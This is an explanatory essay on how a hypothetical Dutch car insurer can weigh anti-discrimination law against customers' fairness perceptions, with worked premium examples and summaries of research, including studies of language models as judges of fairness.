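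## Designing and deploying automated decisions under both standards

A car insurer that sets premiums with a statistical model must obey anti-discrimination law, and it also has reasons to care whether customers find the premiums fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, reports early evidence that when people consider an institution's automated decisions unfair, its reputation suffers and they become more willing to leave it.

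The insurer should measure legal compliance and perceived fairness separately, because in a combined score, high ratings from customers could offset unlawful pricing. It must comply with the law whatever its customers think, but it can choose to keep an unpopular lawful practice if the alternatives are worse.

Suppose a Dutch insurer has 1,000 customers in two districts, and that its premiums only need to cover claims:

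| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 600 | 400 |
| Customers from an ethnic minority | 60 | 240 |
| Average claims per driver | €300 | €450 |

### Choosing inputs

EU law rules out sex as an input. Postcode is harder. It predicts claims, and it is lawful unless it causes indirect discrimination that the insurer cannot justify, but Dutch respondents rated it well below neutral for fairness. The insurer could use it fully, partly or not at all:

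| Weight given to postcode | Premium in North | Premium in South | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | €300 | €450 | €0 |
| Half | €330 | €405 | €36 |
| None | €360 | €360 | €72 |

The error is the difference between a customer's premium and the average claims in that district. All three options bring in €360,000, so dropping postcode costs the insurer nothing if it keeps all its customers. But if a competitor that still uses postcodes wins over all the northern drivers, the insurer collects €360 from each of the 400 southern drivers, whose claims average €450, and loses €36,000 a year. A ban on postcode pricing for all insurers would remove this risk, but a single insurer cannot impose one.

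The insurer could instead replace postcode with a device that records how people drive, which the Dutch respondents rated above neutral. How much accuracy this preserves depends on why claims are higher in South, because the device would detect hard braking but not a high rate of car theft. The insurer would also have to pay for the devices and might lose customers who do not want one.

### Testing for unlawful disparity

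When the model gives postcode full weight, minority customers pay an average of €420 and other customers about €334, even though it contains no information about ethnic origin. The €86 gap may still be lawful if the insurer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to match premiums to risk. That would be harder to argue because the half-weight model reduces the gap to €43, and a court could ask why the insurer did not use it.

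Chien and colleagues identify the search for an equally accurate but less discriminatory model as one of the main areas where research could help investigators. In this example no such model exists, because narrowing the gap always reduces accuracy. But a real model has dozens of inputs, and the insurer may find several versions that predict about equally well but differ in their effects on minorities.

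The size of the disparity also depends on how the insurer measures it. On average, other customers pay 0.80 times what minority customers pay. But only 20 percent of minority customers get the lower premium, compared with 77 percent of other customers, a ratio of 0.26. The four-fifths rule would not help the insurer choose between these measures, because it concerns selection for jobs.

Most insurers do not record their customers' ethnic origin, so they cannot calculate either ratio directly. They could estimate it from neighbourhood statistics, but this would miss any difference between groups within a district. They could ask customers to volunteer the information, though those who answer may not be representative, and some may suspect their answers will affect their premiums. An independent auditor could hold the answers and give the insurer only the totals, which would cost more but keep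 individual answers from the people who set prices.

Testing should also cover what happens after a customer buys a policy, because an insurer can charge two people the same premium and still treat their claims differently. Two of the American cases Chien and colleagues examined involve insurers. Customers in Texas and Florida alleged that Allstate's credit scoring led to higher premiums for minority applicants, and the case ended in a settlement. Homeowners in the Midwest alleged that State Farm's software predicted more fraud among black policyholders and that their claims then received more scrutiny.

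### Testing public acceptance

A survey for the insurer has to ask specifically about fairness, because people can think a system works well without thinking it fair. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) describes an American survey about a program that scores people's finances. Fifty-four percent of respondents thought the program would be good at identifying good customers, but only 32 percent thought it would be fair to the people it scored. It may add little to ask also whether a practice is acceptable, since *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) found hardly any difference between ratings of fairness and acceptability for price discrimination.

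The sample needs enough people from each affected group, because their views may differ. In the American survey, 45 percent of black respondents and 25 percent of white respondents thought it fair to use such a program to judge someone's financial responsibility. A survey of the insurer's typical customers would mostly measure opinion in North.

Respondents should also compare complete price lists, because someone who objects to the use of postcodes in the abstract may object more to paying another €60. To reduce the influence of self-interest, the insurer could describe an unfamiliar city without saying which district the respondent would live in. It should decide in advance what result would make it change the model, because otherwise it can always find a reason to disregard an unwelcome answer.

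### Setting prices

Once the insurer has estimated each customer's risk, it could add a charge for customers who are unlikely to switch. Anti-discrimination law forbids this only if the charge falls more heavily on a protected group without justification, but the public strongly dislikes it. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports surveys in which a majority considered online price discrimination unfair and favoured a ban.

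They argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies to disclose the most controversial forms and to obtain customers' consent in advance, and that companies do neither. If they are right, the insurer's price is unpopular and also creates a legal problem, under data protection law rather than anti-discrimination law. The insurer could ask for consent, but few customers would knowingly agree to pay more for being loyal. Dropping the extra charge would reduce profit somewhat but would not make the risk estimates less accurate.

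### Explanations and appeals

If a southern driver asks why she pays €450, the true and simple answer is that claims in her district cost that much on average. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about some automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It is debatable whether a car premium affects someone seriously enough for this right to apply.

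The way the insurer phrases the explanation may affect how fair the premium seems. Morse and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations that cited a similar past case lowered ratings of fairness the most, but only when participants saw several styles of explanation, whereas each driver would normally see one.

Customers also need someone to appeal to. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 150 law students and young lawyers who should answer for an unfair recruitment program. The respondents held the company that uses or owns the program accountable, whereas software developers in an earlier study mostly named their own team. An insurer is unlikely to satisfy customers by referring their complaints to its software supplier.

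Appeals can correct a wrong address or add information missing from the model, such as that a southern driver keeps her car in a guarded garage, but they can also widen the disparity. Suppose the insurer reduces the premium to €300 for southern drivers who complain and have a good reason, and that 80 of the 160 majority drivers there succeed but only 24 of the 240 minority drivers do, because fewer of them appeal. The average gap between the groups rises from €86 to €91, even though every decision was reasonable and the successful customers are probably pleased with the process. To avoid this, the insurer could ask all southern drivers whether they have a guarded garage and give the reduction to everyone who does, though this would take more work and bring in less money.

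### Building people's judgements into the model

An insurer can use a survey to learn that people dislike its model, but researchers have also developed ways to use people's judgements in building one. The simplest is to exclude any input that too few people approve of. An insurer that does this should also count how many people approve of the whole set of inputs, as Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues have proposed. If 70 percent of people approve of each of three inputs, anywhere from 10 to 70 percent may approve of all three, depending on whether the same people object each time. Selecting inputs this way does not ensure that the resulting prices are lawful.

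Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, collect judgements about pairs of people. They assume that most people cannot define fairness but can recognise particular cases of it. Each participant sees two people's details and says that the two should be treated the same, that one should be treated at least as well as the other, or that neither applies.

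Applied to the insurer, the method would work as follows. Suppose the model decides whether each driver gets the standard price or a surcharge. Let *P*(*i*) be driver *i*'s chance of the standard price, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be the share of judges who say that driver *j* should be treated at least as well as driver *i*. The computer looks for the model, or random mixture of models, that makes the fewest prediction errors, subject to two conditions:

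*P*(*i*) − *P*(*j*) ≤ *γ* + *α*ᵢⱼ for every pair, with *α*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0

(sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*α*ᵢⱼ over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs shown to judges) ≤ *η*

Here *γ* is a difference small enough to ignore, *α*ᵢⱼ is any difference beyond that, and *η* limits the average violation. Suppose Anna has an 80 percent chance of the standard price, Ben has a 50 percent chance, and *γ* is 0.1. Then *α*ᵢⱼ is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. If 60 percent of judges think Ben should be treated at least as well as Anna, the pair adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the sum. If only 10 percent think so, it adds 0.02.

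The method therefore handles disagreement by giving more weight to demands that more judges share. The demands can conflict with accuracy but never with one another, because charging everyone the same satisfies them all. For the same reason, judges cannot require the model to treat Ben better than Anna, which someone who favours affirmative measures might want.

Jung and colleagues intend the judges to be people whom the decisions affect or experts who know the context, but the judges in their preliminary study were 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said which pairs should receive equal predictions. For some students, allowing slightly more prediction errors removed most violations of these demands. For others, the algorithm could do little better than a mix of the most accurate model and random guesses. All the difficulty of satisfying the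 students' 1,432 demands together came from about a quarter of them.

The students could see each defendant's race and take it into account. A panel of drivers might likewise make demands that reflect prejudice, and a demand that most of them share would count heavily. Jung's method can also limit group disparities, so the insurer could add such a limit and then test the finished model against the law.

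Other methods use different judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses judgements about which people are equally deserving, and needs them for only a small sample of people. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) uses comparisons to find out how much someone minds each type of error and disparities between groups, and how they would trade errors against disparities.

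For WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues collected judgements from people with a stake in the decisions. A charity in Pittsburgh had to choose which organisation should receive each donation of food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own preferences, partly by comparing possible recipients. For each donation, every person's model ranked the organisations, and the program added up the points each organisation earned for its place in each ranking. This tends to produce compromises, since an organisation that nearly everyone ranks second can beat one that some people rank first and others rank low.

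An insurer would find this harder than a charity did, because its participants would be voting on their own bills. Northern drivers gain from postcode pricing and outnumber southern drivers by three to two. Giving each district equal weight would stop North from winning automatically, but someone would have to choose those weights and could not use the votes to justify the choice.

### When a retrained model changes prices

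Suppose the insurer has been giving postcode full weight and now wants to halve the gap between minority and other customers. It could keep its total income the same, or it could avoid raising anyone's premium:

| | North | South | Gap between groups | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | €300 | €450 | €86 | €360,000 |
| New model, same income | €330 | €405 | €43 | €360,000 |
| New model, no premium rises | €300 | €375 | €43 | €330,000 |

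The second row reduces the disparity but raises the premium for 600 of the 1,000 customers. Dual entitlement suggests that they would object, because their reference price is €300 and their claims have not become more expensive. This is an inference from surveys about goods, wages and rents, which did not cover retrained models. In the doll auction example, few respondents objected to a high price when the proceeds went to charity, so northern drivers might object less if they knew that their extra €30 paid for lower premiums in South. But this money would go to other customers rather than to a charity, and many participants in Erlei's experiments left a store that gave discounts to poorer customers, even though their own price had not changed.

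Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019), in *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, turn the same idea into a mathematical condition. They cite Kahneman and colleagues and argue that people may resist a new system that satisfies anti-discrimination law if it makes them worse off. For each group *k*, let *B*ₖ be the share of members who receive a favourable decision. An update then has to satisfy

*B*ₖ(new model) ≥ *B*ₖ(old model) for every group *k*.

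They tried this on records of about 45,000 people, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year and counting that prediction as the favourable decision:

| | Women with a favourable decision | Men with a favourable decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 26% | 84.6% |
| Model that reduces the gap | 13% | 20% | 83.7% |
| Model that reduces the gap and makes neither group worse off | 24% | 27% | 80.8% |

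Protecting men's position lowered accuracy by nearly three more percentage points. In police data on people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, the same condition lowered accuracy only from 71.4 to 71 percent. The loss of accuracy therefore has to be worked out for each model.

The condition protects groups but not the individuals within them. The share of men with a favourable decision can rise while thousands of men lose theirs to other men, and each man who lost his would have the complaint that dual entitlement predicts. Ali and colleagues also did not ask anyone whether the updated models seemed fair. The nearest evidence comes from Tong and colleagues, whose participants preferred to keep an existing difference in accuracy between two races, but they judged a single hypothetical system and experienced no change in their own treatment.

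The insurer could also charge new northern customers €330 and let existing ones keep paying €300. Many Canadians would have let a landlord charge a new tenant more, so this may be the least unpopular way to raise prices. But 90 percent of the existing northern customers belong to the majority, so this would preserve much of the old disparity. Corning Glass Works protected its existing night inspectors' higher wages in a similar way, and the US Supreme Court ruled against it. A pay case does not decide what a European insurer may do, but it shows why protecting reference terms can be legally risky when those terms reflect an earlier disparity.

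American law has sometimes protected people's existing positions. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a Michigan school district that had laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. According to the leading opinion, losing a job is a heavier burden than not being hired. Ali and colleagues suggest that the Court applied a similar principle in *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), but that case was about who may challenge a legal settlement.

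If the old premiums are unlawful, northern drivers' attachment to them is not a reason to keep them. The insurer can still choose who pays for the correction. It could pay the €30,000 itself, pass it on to northern drivers, or phase in their increase while reducing southern premiums immediately. Phasing in the increase spreads the loss, but the insurer pays part of it until the increase is complete.

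### How ratings can mislead

An insurer can get a good fairness rating without changing its prices. Morse and colleagues asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine applying to a company that used a hiring algorithm. Some read that the algorithm ignored applicants' race, sex and age. Others read that it satisfied demographic parity, or that it gave capable applicants in each group an equal chance. A further group read nothing about fairness. Participants rated only the version that ignored demographic traits as fairer than the one with no fairness feature, and it also made them more interested in applying. The researchers had expected it to be the least convincing of the three approaches.

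Leaving a protected characteristic out of a model does not remove the proxies for it. The Dutch insurer could truthfully advertise that its model ignores ethnic origin, and its minority customers would still pay €86 more on average.

Favourable decisions also raise fairness ratings. According to Morse and colleagues, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that people considered an algorithm fairer when it had judged them favourably. If the insurer gave every customer €50 off for the first year, its ratings might improve while the gap between the groups stayed the same. A survey of only its current customers would also miss people who had found the premium too high and gone elsewhere.

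Explanations may affect perceived fairness less than the decision itself does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment with five styles of explanation, including one that reported the results of an audit. The explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but how fair they thought it was depended more on whether it was favourable.

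The insurer can check whether an explanation informs people or merely reassures them. It could randomly split respondents into two groups, and show one a model with a large ethnic gap and the other a model with none. It would give both groups the same explanation and tell each the size of its model's gap. If the explanation raises both groups' ratings equally, it is not helping people tell a better model from a worse one, and the insurer should not treat the higher ratings as evidence that its prices have improved.

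Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that a fair system must pass a formal audit and that the people subject to its decisions must also judge it fair. They plan workshops and interviews to work out how formal and perceived fairness are related, and have not yet tested the approach. They want people's judgements to be well informed, which would help with misleading explanations, but well-informed people can still object to losing an unfair advantage. If the northern drivers understood the new premiums perfectly and rejected them, a model that corrected unlawful discrimination would fail under this framework. It would be better to report the result of each test and follow the law when they conflict.

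Tong and colleagues argue that fairness measures should reflect what people expect, including their acceptance of some differences between groups. Such measures could help an insurer choose among lawful models, but using them to test legality would be circular. People often accept a difference because they assume it has a legitimate cause, and an audit is supposed to check that assumption.

### Language models as judges of fairness

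An insurer might hope to save time by asking a language model what the public would think. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, tried this with the snow shovel question. Their first draft used GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision used GPT-4, which is also old by now. They told the model to answer as a person with one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and raised the price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination of outlook and price.

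GPT-4 always called the increase to $20 unfair in its left-leaning roles and was more accepting in its more conservative ones. Larger increases generally got worse ratings. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Eighty-two percent of the Canadians had objected, and a researcher could get close to that figure by choosing a suitable mixture of roles. But the researcher's choice would then determine a figure that a survey is supposed to measure.

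GPT-4 may also have learned the original result from its training data. Horton and colleagues therefore changed the goods and the setting, such as to a bakery charging more for bread before a holiday, and translated the original question into ten languages. The political pattern mostly remained, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was only repeating the shovel study. It could still have been repeating common beliefs about what socialists and libertarians think.

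*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. The models answered questions that 150 people had already answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives items he values at $73. He has more than a quarter of the total, but he might still prefer another pirate's share. The models' yes-or-no answers matched the corresponding person's 55 to 67 percent of the time. Larger models did no better, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, matched 61 percent of the time. Because people also disagreed with one another, even a model that always gave the majority's answer would not have reached 100 percent.

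The models applied stricter standards than people. They were more likely than people to call a division fair when no pirate preferred anyone else's share, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only weaker conditions. Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers. These models learned to give the most common answer but did not reproduce the range of opinion, which an insurer also needs to know.

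Models were also stricter than people in *Outraged AI* (2025), which tested whether they would give up money to punish someone who had divided 30 units unfairly. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high as the split became more unequal, and cost generally affected their decisions less.

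On statistical discrimination, models can resemble people more closely. In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, participants read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and someone who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Ninety-three percent thought the two were equally likely to be doctors, and participants rated the speaker negatively for fairness, accuracy and intelligence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on the same case. Both models also rated the speaker negatively, and most of Claude's ratings were the lowest possible. A model can therefore agree with the average person while its ratings vary much less than people's do.

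None of these studies tests whether a model can apply the law. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, come closer. They asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical answers to 25 legal questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or what interest rate a loan should have. About half the people gave an ideal figure, and the others, like the models, gave one that was legally reasonable. American law often relies partly on ordinary people's views of what is reasonable, so lay opinion is part of the legal standard on many of these questions.

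The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. They were more favourable to governments and corporations, and closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues describe these findings as suggestive and call for more research. If the same patterns hold for insurance, a model's answers would tend to favour the insurer and would be least reliable for the customers most likely to face discrimination.

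A model that imitates lay opinion would also be a poor legal adviser wherever the two standards differ. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model does this. Researchers had asked lay people and respondents from two American law schools whether someone had consented to a contract, whether the contract was fair, and whether a court would enforce it. Lay people rated enforceability highest and fairness lowest, so they distinguished the two. Putting the same questions to a model can show which group it resembles.

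Following the law also requires consistency. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models as judges of legal cases, varying details such as the demographics of the people involved. It found widespread inconsistency and bias, and the bias was stronger for demographic details than for other facts. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. A judge who decided cases this way would break the rule that the insurer wanted help with.

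Language models can still help an insurer find confusing questions before a survey begins, or suggest objections that its staff have overlooked. Replacing the survey with a model saves little money. Patel and colleagues paid participants about $12.57 an hour for a task that took less than seven minutes, so surveying all 500 people cost roughly $700 in wages.
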